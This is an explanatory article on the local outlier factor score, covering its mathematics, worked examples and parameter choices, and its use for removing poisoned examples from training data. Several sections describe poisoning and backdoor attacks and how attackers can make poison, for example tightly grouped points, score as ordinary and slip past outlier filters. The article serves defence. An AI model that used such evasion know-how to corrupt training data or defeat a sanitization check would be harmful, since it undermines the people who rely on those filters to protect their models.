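# Local outlier factor (LOF) and the detection of poisoned training data

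## Outliers, local density and poisoned training data

The local outlier factor (LOF) is a score for how isolated a data point is compared with the points around it. Four computer scientists published it in 2000 as a general tool for finding exceptions in databases. People who train machine-learning models have since used it to remove training examples that an attacker may have planted. The inventors of LOF started from the definition in Hawkins's *Identification of Outliers* (1980), which describes an outlier as an observation that "deviates so much from other observations as to arouse suspicions" that a different mechanism generated it.

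An outlier method measures how much a data point deviates, but the analyst wants to know what mechanism produced it and usually cannot observe that. For example, if a thermometer in a cold store breaks and reports 85 degrees, the reading deviates because of a fault. If someone leaves the door open in July, the reading also deviates, though the thermometer is working. If the thermometer breaks by sticking at its usual value, a fault produces every reading, but they all look ordinary. The user therefore has to infer the mechanism from the deviation, and this inference is where most of the difficulty with poisoned data arises.

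### Global and local outliers

Shortly before LOF appeared, the database researchers Edwin Knorr and Raymond Ng proposed a simple rule for detecting outliers. A point is an outlier if at least a chosen percentage of the data, pct, lies farther from it than a chosen distance, dmin. Because the same two values apply everywhere, the rule finds global outliers, points that are remote by the standard of the whole data set. In *LOF*, the paper that introduced the score, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, including Ng, used a drawing of 502 points in the plane to show what such a rule misses.

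Four hundred of the points form a loose cluster, a hundred form a dense one, and the other two, o1 and o2, are strays. The rule easily finds o1, which lies well away from both clusters. The other stray, o2, sits just outside the dense cluster and is closer to it than any point in the loose cluster is to its own nearest neighbour. It still looks like a stray because the points next to it are much closer to each other than it is to them. This makes o2 a local outlier, a point that is unusual compared with its surroundings but not with the data set as a whole.

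Suppose that neighbours in the loose cluster are 1 unit apart, neighbours in the dense cluster are 0.1 apart, and o2 lies 0.5 from the dense cluster. If dmin is 0.4, all 501 other points lie farther than dmin from o2, so the rule can flag it, but the same is true of each of the 400 points in the loose cluster. If dmin is 0.8, several dense points lie within dmin of o2, while the loose points still have no other point that close. Any percentage that flags o2 then also flags all 400 loose points, and some percentages flag the loose points but not o2.

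Breunig and colleagues slightly overstate the second half of this argument when they write that o2 always has more points within dmin than a point in the loose cluster. When dmin is about as wide as the loose cluster itself, a point in the middle of that cluster has hundreds of neighbours, and o2 may have fewer. But at that distance o2 has nearly the same neighbours as every point in the dense cluster, so little separates it from them. They are still right that no sensible single cut-off flags o2 but not the clusters.

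Ranking the points instead of applying a cutoff does not help. The k-NN distance score ranks each point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. With k = 1 and the numbers above, every loose point scores 1 and the outlier o2 scores 0.5, so 400 ordinary points rank above o2.

Dividing the gap around a point by the gap around its neighbours does help. The gap around o2 is five times the gap around its neighbours (0.5 against 0.1), whereas for a point in a loose cluster the two gaps are equal. LOF refines this ratio by averaging over the k nearest neighbours, which makes it more stable. A score of about 1 is ordinary, and a score well above 1 indicates an outlier. Because the score measures a degree of outlyingness, the user has to choose the threshold.

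### From clustering to LOF

Markus Breunig, Hans-Peter Kriegel and Jörg Sander worked at the University of Munich, and Ng at the University of British Columbia. Their work on outliers grew out of density-based clustering, which treats a cluster as a region where points lie close together. In DBSCAN, the best-known method of this kind, the user sets a radius and a minimum number of points, MinPts. A point with at least MinPts points inside its radius is a core object, chains of neighbouring core objects make up a cluster, and any point that belongs to no cluster is noise. This is a crude way to define outliers because it only labels a point as noise or not, the label changes with the settings, and using one radius for the whole data set brings back the problem of the 502 points.

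A later method, OPTICS, avoids the single radius by ordering the points so that an analyst can read off the clusters for a whole range of radii. The order depends on the core-distance of a point, which is the smallest radius at which the point becomes a core object, and on the reachability-distance of p from o, which is the larger of their actual distance and the core-distance of o. In 1999 Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues built an outlier factor from these two quantities in *OPTICS-OF*, removing the upper limit on the radius so that both always had a value. They tested it on a smaller dataset similar to the 502-point drawing, with two clusters of 20 points each and three strays. The strays scored 3.6, 2.0 and 1.4, and all 40 cluster points scored between 0.993 and 1.003. The stray that scored 1.4 was the one beside the dense cluster, which is the stray that no global rule isolates. Its score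 stood out only because the clusters were so even that all their points scored very close to 1, and real data seldom contain such even clusters.

The LOF paper, published a year later, used the same score without needing clusters and analysed it mathematically. It kept only one parameter, MinPts (k in this report).

"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" gives fraud detection as an application, but tests the score on synthetic points, television images, German footballers and ice-hockey players. In one hockey test, the top outlier was Vladimir Konstantinov, with a score of 2.4. Konstantinov was not trying to keep his score below a detection threshold, but someone who poisons training data may design examples to do so.

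### How attackers poison training data

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, to label new ones. An attacker who can add examples to the training data, or alter those already there, can influence what the classifier learns. This is called poisoning, and each added or altered example is a poison point. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by the attacker's goal.

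Some attackers want the model to fail in general. In one early attack that NIST describes, the attackers filled spam emails with words typical of legitimate mail. A filter that learned from these emails began to block legitimate mail, which made it useless. The systematic version of such an attack is an optimization problem with another one inside it:

choose the poison points P to maximize L(V, θ\*), where θ\* minimizes L(D ∪ P, θ)

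Here D is the clean training data, V is a separate set of clean examples, θ is the model's parameters and L is its error. For each candidate set P, the attacker must work out what the victim would learn from it, then shift the points to make that model worse. Researchers often call these attacks "optimal", which is true only if nobody inspects the data before training.

Label flipping is a cruder attack, in which the attacker changes labels but not inputs, for example by labeling some spam "legitimate". It requires no knowledge of the model, but according to NIST, ruining a model this way may require poisoning a large share of the training data. Flipping labels at random usually does far less damage than flipping the best set, but finding that set is computationally intractable, so attackers rely on rules of thumb. In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead changes the inputs slightly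 and leaves the labels correct. This suits an attacker who can submit files but can't control how others label them.

A backdoor leaves the model working normally except when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a minimal case. They put a small red square into a random 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and changed the labels of those images to a single class. The aim of such an attack is that a red square on any new picture will then push the model towards that class. Poisoning that raises the overall error usually shows up when someone measures the model's accuracy. A good backdoor barely moves the accuracy on clean inputs, so the training data are one of the few places to look for it. (Targeted attacks also spare most inputs. They make the model misclassify a few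 particular examples, with no trigger.)

Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter; and an incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. There, attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, producing a group of near-copies rather than scattered outliers. All three systems kept learning from data sent by the public.

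### Why poison should stand out, and when it need not

Data sanitization means removing suspicious examples before training. It assumes that poisoned samples are, in NIST's wording, "typically different" from samples that no adversary controls. The reasoning is roughly that an attacker can add only a few points, and if those points looked just like clean data, the model would learn the same things from them as from clean data, and the attack would achieve nothing. Poison that works therefore has to differ from clean data, and a method that detects differences should find it.

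*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) considers attacks on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and predict a class from the sign of the sum. A poison point with a larger sum can cause more error in training, and the sum is limited only by the range of values the attacker may use. An attacker with few points therefore does best to push each one far out.

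They illustrate this with two round clouds of 25 training points each, centred 1.5 units to the left and right of the origin. An attacker can add a single point anywhere in a square that reaches 4 units from the origin in each direction. The optimization moves the point to the edge of the square, and the line between the two classes shifts visibly. Every position on that edge is more than three standard deviations from the nearer cloud's centre, so almost any outlier method would detect a point there.

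But the attacker in this example made no attempt to hide, as Paudice and colleagues acknowledge, and they found flipped labels much harder to detect. A flipped example has an ordinary input, and only its pairing with the label is odd. Sanitization correctly assumes that effective poison must differ from clean data in some way. But that difference may not be a distance, may be small, or may lie outside the features used to compute an outlier score. NIST describes a trade-off in which stealthier attacks lose some of their effect. The size of that loss has to be measured for each attack.

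Khaddaj and colleagues go further, arguing that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the correct label "cat" in place. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. They concede that the hats would need more careful editing for the pictures to pass as untouched photographs. They also point out that a tennis ball works as a trigger on ImageNet models that nobody poisoned. Neither demonstration involves LOF, but the argument applies to it as to any other filter. Filters that search for outliers assume that poison and clean data separate in the representation the filter uses. This is often the embedding, the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an input. Khaddaj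 and colleagues grant that the assumption holds for a broad range of attacks, but note that an attacker who knows about it can try to break it.

In Hawkins's terms, a poison point comes from a different mechanism by definition, but it may not deviate from the other data, as with the thermometer stuck at its usual value. Clean data also contain rare but genuine examples, comparable to the open door in July, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that models often need features that only a few examples carry. A filter that removes whatever deviates will remove some of these examples, so it can harm a model that nobody attacked.

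### Two different boundaries

Writers on poisoning often place an attack point "near the boundary", which can mean near the edge of the data or near a classifier's decision boundary. The edge of the data is the region where the clean points thin out. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes a "close frontier delimiting the contour" of the observations. The decision boundary is the surface where a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. Unlike the edge of the data, it depends on labels and a model that has learned from them. Paudice and colleagues, however, use "decision boundary" for the surface that an outlier detector draws around the bulk of its training data, which is an edge in the sense used here.

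In the two-cloud example, the decision boundary can be far from the edge of the data. The clean classifier's boundary runs close to the vertical line halfway between the centres. At the midpoint, on that line, the data are still about three tenths as dense as at a centre, so a point there has many neighbours. Four units to the right of the origin, the density is only about half a per cent of its value at a centre. That spot is at the edge of the data and deep inside one class's region. A point 4 units straight up from the midpoint is both on the decision boundary and far outside the data.

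LOF depends only on density. If the score is computed without labels, a point midway between the two clouds of data gets an ordinary score whichever label it has, even though a wrong label there directly affects the classifier's decision boundary.

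## Computing the LOF score

Computing LOF requires a data set, a distance measure d(p, o) between two points, and k, the number of neighbours to use. Most users choose straight-line distance for d, while choosing k needs a separate discussion. The calculation measures how far each point is from its neighbours, converts those distances into a density, and compares each point's density with those of its neighbours.

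### From distances to a score

The k-distance of a point p is the distance from p to its k-th nearest neighbour. Several points can be equally far from p, so Breunig and colleagues define the k-distance as the distance for which at least k other points are no farther from p and at most k − 1 are closer. The k-distance is smaller where the data are denser.

The neighbourhood of p, or N(p), contains every other point whose distance from p is no greater than the k-distance. Ties can give it more than k members. If one point lies 1 unit from p, two lie 2 units away and three lie 3 units away, the 4-distance of p is 3, and the neighbourhood for k = 4 has six members. The original formulas therefore divide by |N(p)|, the number of points in N(p). *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) divides by k instead, which gives the same result when there are no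 ties. A program that keeps exactly k neighbours has to drop some of the tied points, so its scores may depend on the order of the rows. Ties are common when the features are counts or yes/no values.

The next step replaces the distance between p and each neighbour o with the reachability distance of p from o:

reach-dist(p, o) = max{ k-distance(o), d(p, o) }

This is the reachability-distance of OPTICS, with the k-distance of o as the core-distance. The formula uses the k-distance of the neighbour o, not p, which is easy to get wrong in code. As a result, the reachability distance of p from o can differ from that of o from p. Erich Schubert, who analysed LOF and its variants in his thesis at the University of Munich, writes the measure with an arrow to show this asymmetry.

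The replacement smooths the score. Inside a cluster, the exact distance between two points is largely a matter of chance. One pair may lie 0.1 apart and another 0.5 apart, although the cluster is equally dense around both. Because LOF computes density as one divided by a distance, small chance differences between short distances would produce large differences in density. The reachability distance removes this variation by treating every point within the k-distance of o as equally far from o. A larger k increases the k-distance, which smooths the score more but discards the exact distances of more points from o.

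The local reachability density (lrd) of p is one divided by its average reachability distance from its neighbours:

lrd(p) = 1 / [ (1/|N(p)|) · Σ reach-dist(p, o) ], summing over all o in N(p)

It becomes infinite if p has at least k exact duplicates, a case that needs separate treatment. The LOF score is then the average lrd of the neighbours divided by the lrd of p:

LOF(p) = [ (1/|N(p)|) · Σ lrd(o) ] / lrd(p), again summing over all o in N(p)

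A score of 3 means that the area around each of p's neighbours is, on average, three times as dense as the area around p. A score below 1 means that p is in a denser area than its neighbours are, on average.

The lrd is a density only in a loose sense. In *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates*, Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel compare it with the density estimates statisticians use, in which each data point contributes the same total amount of density, spread over the space around it. In LOF, each neighbour contributes one divided by its reachability distance, and the total of this contribution over all space is infinite. Even within a fixed radius, the total is larger for neighbours in dense regions than for those in sparse ones. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the estimate is a heuristic with little theoretical support, although they expect the k-distance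 cap to help, since without it a neighbour at distance 0 would contribute an infinite density. An lrd is therefore useful only in comparison with other lrds from the same data.

### A worked example

Take five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, and let k = 2. The first four form a small cluster, and the last one lies apart from it.

| Point | Neighbours | k-distance | Reachability distances from them | Average | lrd | LOF |
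| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 | 2/9 | 3 |

The nearest neighbours of the point at 7 are at 3 and 2, which are 4 and 5 units away. Both distances exceed the neighbours' k-distances, so the reachability distances are also 4 and 5. Their average is 4.5, which gives the point an lrd of 2/9. Both neighbours have an lrd of 2/3, so the point's LOF score is 2/3 divided by 2/9, which is 3.

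The smoothing affects the point at 1, which lies 1 unit from the point at 0. The k-distance of the point at 0 is 2, so the reachability distance between them is 2. If LOF used plain distances, the average distance would be 1 for the two inner points, which have a neighbour on either side, and 1.5 for the two end points, whose neighbours both lie on the same side. The four cluster points would then score 1.5, 0.83, 0.83 and 1.5 instead of 1, and the stray would score 3.75. The end points would look mildly outlying only because they are at the end of a row.

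Moving the stray farther out raises its score without limit. If it were at 70 instead of 7, it would score 45. The other four points would still score 1, because the stray is not among the two nearest neighbours of any of them. Multiplying all five positions by ten would not change any score, because LOF is a ratio of distances.

*A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng, 2023) omits the inverse from its printed formula for the lrd. Code that followed this formula would give the stray in this example a score of 1/3, so a score well below 1 for an obvious outlier suggests an inverted ratio.

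The other error comes from counting a point as its own neighbour. The original definition excludes p from N(p), but Muhr and colleagues point out that a program scoring new points against a stored data set searches the whole set, because it has no information on whether a new point is already stored. If someone stores all five points and then scores the point at 7 as a new point, its two nearest neighbours are itself and the point at 3. The average reachability distance is still 4.5, but the average lrd of the neighbours falls from 2/3 to 4/9, and the score falls from 3 to 2. Anyone filtering the stored data should therefore use a routine that excludes each point from its own neighbourhood.

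### Why points deep in a cluster score near 1

Breunig and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table holds generally. Their Lemma 1 concerns a set of points C, such as a cluster. Let r-min and r-max be the smallest and largest reachability distances between points of C, and let ε = r-max/r-min − 1. A point p is deep in C if all its nearest neighbours belong to C and all of their nearest neighbours do too. For every such point,

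1/(1 + ε) ≤ LOF(p) ≤ 1 + ε

Every reachability distance used to compute the lrd of p lies between r-min and r-max, so their average does too, and the lrd lies between 1/r-max and 1/r-min. The same is true of each neighbour's lrd. The ratio of any two such lrds therefore lies between r-min/r-max and r-max/r-min, which are the two bounds. If r-max is 20% larger than r-min, for example, then ε = 0.2 and every deep point in the cluster scores between 0.83 and 1.2.

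Taken literally, the lemma gives a loose bound, because r-max covers all pairs of points in C, including pairs on opposite sides. For 400 points in a 20-by-20 grid, 1 unit apart, with k = 10, the smallest reachability distance is 2 and opposite corners are almost 27 units apart. ε is therefore more than 12, and the lemma allows scores from about 0.07 to 13. But the proof only uses reachability distances between points and their nearest neighbours. In the grid, these run from 2 to 3, which puts every score between 0.67 and 1.5. Only this narrower reading of the lemma supports the paper's claim that most points in the large, loose cluster of its 502-point drawing score close to 1.

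A point can be "deep" without being near the middle of its cluster. The condition concerns lists of neighbours, so in the five-point example all four cluster points count as deep, including those at 0 and 3.

### Bounds for any point

Theorem 1 extends the result to all points, including those outside any cluster. It uses two groups of reachability distances. The direct ones run from p to its neighbours, and the indirect ones run from those neighbours to their own neighbours. Then

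direct-min / indirect-max ≤ LOF(p) ≤ direct-max / indirect-min

where min and max mark the smallest and largest distance in each group. The reasoning is the same as for the lemma. The lrd of p is at most 1/direct-min, and the lrd of each neighbour is at least 1/indirect-max, so their ratio is at least direct-min/indirect-max. The upper bound follows in the same way.

Breunig and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a point some way outside a cluster, using k = 3. Its smallest direct distance is four times the largest indirect one, and its largest direct distance is six times the smallest indirect one, so its score must lie between 4 and 6. In the five-point example, the stray point has direct distances of 4 and 5 and indirect distances of 1 and 2, so its score must lie between 2 and 5. The actual score is 3.

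How far apart the bounds lie depends on how much the distances vary within each group. Suppose that both groups vary by up to a fraction x above and below their midpoints, and let R be the direct midpoint divided by the indirect one. The gap between the upper and lower bound is then

R · 4x / (1 − x²)

With R = 5 and x = 10%, the bounds are 4.1 and 6.1, so the score is close to R. With x = 50%, the bounds are 1.7 and 15, a range too wide to be much use. The variation is small when all the neighbours of p belong to the same cluster. That is true of o2, the stray beside the dense cluster in the 502-point drawing, but not of o1, whose neighbours come from both clusters.

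The theorem also implies that a point can have a low score either because it is close to its neighbours or because its neighbours are far from theirs.

### When the neighbours lie in several clusters

For a point such as o1, Theorem 1 can be nearly useless, because it compares the largest distance in one cluster with the smallest in another. Theorem 2 repairs this by splitting the neighbours of p into groups, normally one for each cluster, and bounding each group separately. If group i contains a share s(i) of the neighbours, then

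LOF(p) ≥ [ Σ s(i) · direct-min(i) ] · [ Σ s(i) / indirect-max(i) ]

and the upper bound has the same form, with direct-max(i) and indirect-min(i). If there is only one group, the formula reduces to Theorem 1. (The worked illustration in the LOF paper divides the first bracket by the second. The theorem and its proof multiply them, which is correct.)

Suppose that k = 6 and that p has three neighbours in a dense cluster and three in a loose one, all at a reachability distance of 5. The indirect distances are all 0.5 in the dense cluster and all 2.5 in the loose one. Theorem 1 only shows that the score lies between 5/2.5 = 2 and 5/0.5 = 10. Theorem 2 gives 5 · (0.5/0.5 + 0.5/2.5) = 6 for both bounds, so the score is exactly 6.

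This is the average of 10 and 2, the scores that p would have if all its neighbours came from the dense cluster or all from the loose one. The three neighbours from the dense cluster contribute five sixths of the total, which is more than a user might expect. A point between two clusters can therefore receive a high score even if its distance to its neighbours would be unremarkable in the looser cluster. If only one of p's six neighbours came from the dense cluster, the score would still be 3.3.

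### What the calculation costs

Finding the neighbours takes nearly all the computation. Breunig and colleagues split the program into two stages. The first finds each point's nearest neighbours, up to the largest k of interest, and stores their distances in a table. The second passes over this table twice for each value of k, once to compute the lrds and once to compute the scores. The second stage doesn't need the original data, and its running time is proportional to n, the number of points. For 50,000 points and a largest k of 50, the table holds 2.5 million distances, regardless of how many features each point has.

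The time the first stage takes depends on how quickly the program can find the neighbours of one point. Without a shortcut, it has to compare every pair of points, which for 50,000 points means about 1.25 billion distances, and doubling the number of points quadruples the work. An index is a data structure that groups nearby points so that a search can skip distant groups. For n points, it reduces the time for one search to roughly log n, and the total to n log n. For data with very few features, a simple grid can make each search take constant time.

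Indexes lose this advantage as the number of features grows, because the search can rule out fewer groups. Breunig and colleagues timed their program on random clusters with up to several hundred thousand points, using an index and k = 50. The time grew almost in proportion to n with 2 and 5 features, but the index no longer worked well with 10 and 20. Embeddings usually have hundreds of features, so filtering them will probably require either comparing every pair of points or accepting approximate neighbours.

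Approximate neighbours may harm LOF less than one would expect from their error rate. Schubert tested several approximate searches on ALOI, a collection of images of small objects, with 27 features per image and k = 20. One method runs several curves through the data so that points close together in space tend to be close together on a curve, and compares only points that are near each other on at least one curve. One middling configuration of this method found just 13% of the true nearest neighbours, but LOF still reached an AUC of 0.747, where AUC is the chance that a random outlier ranks above a random ordinary point. Some configurations that found about a quarter of the true neighbours gave better rankings than an exact search and were more than ten times as fast.

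Schubert's explanation is that the errors affect outliers more than cluster members. Inside a cluster, a wrong neighbour is usually another member of the same cluster that lies slightly farther away, so the density hardly changes. An outlier may lose a true neighbour that is also an outlier and get a cluster member in its place, which makes it stand out more. But Schubert used one data set and tried more than 4,000 index variants, so the best results may be partly due to luck. With locality-sensitive hashing, however, which sorts points into buckets that nearby points are likely to share, the rankings did get worse as the search missed more neighbours. Curves of this kind also don't generally solve the problem of high dimensions, because with many features the first few largely determine the order of the points.

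### Simplified LOF

Simplified LOF (SLOF) replaces the lrd with one divided by the k-distance. Muhr and colleagues credit it to Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel (2014), in *Local Outlier Detection Reconsidered*. In full,

SLOF(p) = (1/|N(p)|) · Σ k-distance(p) / k-distance(o), summing over all o in N(p)

so that the score is the average ratio between the k-distance of p and the k-distances of its neighbours. The name is not entirely stable. In their paper on kernel density estimates, the same three researchers use "Simplified-LOF" for the version that keeps the average but takes plain distances instead of reachability distances. The two versions give different scores, so a user who compares results should check which one a program computes.

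SLOF saves one level of neighbour searches. To score a point, it needs the point's neighbours and the k-distance of each, which takes 21 searches for k = 20. LOF also needs the k-distances of the neighbours' neighbours, which can bring the total to 421. This matters when a program scores a few points from scratch. When it scores a whole data set, it has to find every point's neighbours anyway, so SLOF saves only one pass over the stored table.

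SLOF loses the smoothing that the reachability distance provides. In the five-point example, it gives the cluster points scores of 2, 0.75, 0.75 and 2, and the stray 3.75. The stray still ranks first, but the end points of the cluster score more than half as much. A filter that removed everything above 1.5 would delete only the stray under LOF, but three of the five points under SLOF. In *Class SimplifiedLOF*, part of the documentation of the Java data mining library ELKI, Schubert also notes that dropping the reachability distance yields "less stable results on inliers".

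In larger clusters the loss may matter less, at least for ranking. Anderberg and colleagues generated 480 data sets, each with two clusters of 800 points, and labelled the 5% or so of points farthest from each cluster's centre as outliers. LOF and SLOF ranked the outliers about equally well when the two clusters varied in the same number of directions. Both became less accurate when the numbers differed, though LOF declined slightly more slowly. But the researchers gave each method the value of k that worked best on the labels, which someone searching for unknown poison points can't do. They also measured only the ranking, not how many clean points a fixed threshold would remove.

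## Choosing the neighbourhood size, the reference data and the cut-off

Someone who filters training data with LOF has to choose how many neighbours to use, which points to search for them, and how high a score justifies removing an example, all without knowing which examples are poisoned. The order matters because each choice changes the scores used to make the next one. All three choices depend on how the program measures distance.

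### Feature scaling and the distance measure

Rescaling one feature can change LOF, although multiplying every feature by the same number does not. Suppose a spam filter describes each email by its length, from 0 to 10,000 characters, and its number of links, from 0 to 10. Two emails that differ only by 100 characters are 100 units apart, while two that differ only by 8 links are 8 units apart, so LOF practically ignores the links. Min-max scaling corrects this by subtracting each feature's smallest value and dividing by its range, which turns the two differences into 0.01 and 0.8. Muhr and colleagues scaled part of their test data this way and used Euclidean (straight-line) distance throughout.

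The range depends on the most extreme examples, so an attacker who can supply some of them can distort it. A single email with 1,000 links would shrink the difference of 0.8 to 0.008. Taking the range from trusted data avoids this, and so does using the 1st and 99th percentiles of each feature, which a few extreme examples barely change. Scikit-learn's *LocalOutlierFactor* uses Euclidean distance by default and has no option for scaling, so users have to scale the features themselves.

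Some data need a different distance measure. In *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data*, Maus (2026) measures the distance between two strings by the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The dates "2000-01-01" and "1999-12-30" are 8 edits apart, but "200th time", which does not belong among dates, is only 7 edits from the first date. Changing k cannot fix this, so Maus weights each edit by the kinds of character involved. A user can spot an unsuitable distance by reading a few examples next to their nearest neighbours. If the examples have little in common with their neighbours, the scores will not mean much.

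### How scores change with k

LOF scores do not rise or fall steadily as k grows. Breunig and colleagues computed them for a single Gaussian cluster at every k from 2 to 50. The highest score dropped at first, then went up and down before levelling off, and the spread of the scores settled only once k reached 10. In uniformly distributed data, where no point should count as an outlier, some points scored well above 1 when k was below 10.

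"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" recommends computing the scores for a range of neighbourhood sizes k, starting at 10 or more. The lower limit also sets the size of the smallest cluster that can make a nearby point register as an outlier. If a cluster has fewer than k points, its members and the nearby point are among one another's neighbours, and all get similar scores. A lower limit between 10 and 20 worked well for most of the paper's data sets.

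The upper limit for k should be the size of the largest group of similar points that the analyst would want to treat as outliers. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the largest cluster score about 1 at every k from 10 to 50. Points in the smallest are strong outliers from k = 10 to about 35, because their neighbourhoods reach into the middle cluster. Above k = 35, the neighbourhoods of points in the middle cluster also include points from the smallest, and points in the two clusters score similarly. At k = 45, the combined size of these two clusters, their points' neighbourhoods reach the largest cluster, and the 35 points in the middle cluster also become outliers.

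Whether 35 similar points are a small cluster or a group of outliers depends on the application. With poisoned data, the attacker chooses the size of the group. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) derives that LOF can flag all the outliers only if k exceeds the size of the largest outlier group. But a very large k brings in neighbours from unrelated clusters. *SoftPatch+* (2024), which uses LOF to clean the training data of an image anomaly detector, gives this as the reason not to set k too high, and reports better results with k above 5. If the filter scores each class separately, the size of the smallest class also limits k.

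Breunig and colleagues rank each point by its highest score over the range. They reject the minimum because it can hide an outlier completely, and the mean because it dilutes the score. In their example, the points in the middle cluster stand out at only 6 of the 41 values of k from 10 to 50. If such a point scored 3 at those values and 1 at the others, its minimum would be 1 and its mean 1.3.

Using the maximum can also flag more clean points, because each one gets 41 chances to score high. If 1% of clean points exceed a cut-off at each k, anywhere from 1% to 41% could exceed it at least once. The share will usually be nearer 1%, since similar values of k give similar scores. A user who ranks by the maximum should therefore also set the cut-off from maximum scores.

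By default, scikit-learn uses a single k of 20, so a user who wants the maximum has to run it once for each k. The Java toolkit Weka implements the rule of Breunig and colleagues directly, with a default range of 10 to 40. Breunig and colleagues used 30 to 50 in their tests on hockey players and footballers. *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025) credits them with a range such as 5 to 20, which starts below their recommended minimum.

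Users can often detect a poor choice of k by changing it slightly and checking whether a different set of examples crosses the cut-off. Weak outliers are the most sensitive to such changes. *Comparison of outlier detection methods on astronomical image data* (2020) found that the outliers detected with different ranges of k overlapped more among objects scoring over 5 standard deviations above the mean than among those scoring between 3 and 5. Consistent results do not prove that k is right, however, because poison that scores about 1 at every k tried is missed every time.

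### Choosing k automatically

The simplest automatic rules use only the amount of data. *DECOR* (2025), a clustering method, sets k to the square root of the number of points in a cluster and keeps it between fixed limits. That gives a k of 10 for a cluster of 100 points and 100 for a cluster of 10,000. The rule adapts to the size of the clean clusters but does not account for the number of poison points.

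Xu, Kakde and Chaudhuri (2019), in *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor*, choose k together with c, the share of examples to flag. For each pair of values, they take the m = c · n highest-scoring examples and compare them with the next m, using

T = (M-out − M-in) / √[(V-out + V-in) / m]

where M is the mean and V the variance of the logarithms of the LOF scores, "out" marks the flagged examples and "in" the m examples just below them. For a given c, the best k is the one with the largest T, which means the clearest gap at the cut-off. Values of T for different c are not directly comparable, because T also depends on m. Xu and colleagues therefore convert each one to a percentile of the distribution they would expect for that c.

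They tested the method on two synthetic data sets and on measurements from a machine that etches silicon wafers. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged points that are real anomalies with the share of real anomalies that are flagged. The chosen settings scored 0.981, 0.930 and 0.844 on the three data sets, and the best settings they tried scored 0.982, 0.939 and 0.844.

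But all three training sets were clean, and the anomalies were only in the test data. The method still selected cut-offs that flagged 1% of the training data in both synthetic sets and 10% of the 95 normal wafers. It could not select a cut-off of zero, and the highest scores always exceed the next-highest, so T yields some cut-off even when the data are clean. The results support using the method to choose k, but the chosen c does not estimate how much of a data set is poisoned.

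Rahardja, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Select Optimal Parameters for Neighborhood-Based Outlier Detectors?*, also choose k and the cut-off together. They assume that normal points have scores consistent with those of their neighbours and that outliers do not, and they pick the pair of values that best fits this assumption. They report better results than existing methods. However, poison points that sit close together can also have consistent scores.

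Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, instead use data sets with known outliers to predict which settings will suit a new data set. They report an average improvement of 58% over LOF's default settings. How well this works on poisoned data depends on whether the poison resembles the outliers in those data sets, and an attacker has good reason to make sure it doesn't. For a poison filter, a range of k whose upper limit reflects the largest plausible attack is easier to justify than any of these methods, although it discards more clean examples.

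### Scoring the data against themselves or against trusted data

A filter can look for each example's neighbours in the suspect data set itself or in a separate set of trusted data. The first option needs no extra data and is the use Breunig and colleagues designed LOF for. It assumes that poison is scarce and scattered enough for most neighbours of a poison point to be clean. Yang, Rahardja and Fränti (2021) note that most traditional neighbour-based detectors become ineffective when the reference data contain many outliers.

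A modified version of the five-point example from the previous section shows the difference. The cluster stays at 0, 1, 2 and 3, but four poison points at 7, 8, 9 and 10 replace the stray. With k = 2 and all eight points in one set, every point scores exactly 1. If the four cluster points are the only reference data, the poison points score 3, 3.7, 4.3 and 5. Adding more poison points would not change these scores, because new examples are never one another's neighbours.

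Trusted data have to meet stricter conditions in return. They must be free of poison, come from the same source as the clean part of the new data, and include its rare kinds of example. If the trusted emails date from last year and a company has since launched a product, genuine emails about the product may all get high LOF scores. Each class also needs more than k trusted examples. If a class has 20 and k = 20, each example has only 19 others in its class, so its neighbourhood has to include an example from another class.

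If the trusted data are too narrow, the filter flags many examples that a reviewer can recognise as genuine. If the suspect data serve as their own reference and contain too much poison, the poison gets ordinary scores and the reviewer has no sign that the filter has failed. Even a modest trusted set is therefore worth having, if only to compare its results with those of the usual method.

In scikit-learn, the "novelty" setting selects between the two options:

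| | novelty=False (default) | novelty=True |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | score a data set against itself | score new data against trusted data |
| Data given to fit | the suspect data | the trusted data |
| Where neighbours come from | the rest of the suspect data | the trusted data only |
| How to get the results | fit_predict, negative_outlier_factor_ | predict, score_samples, decision_function |

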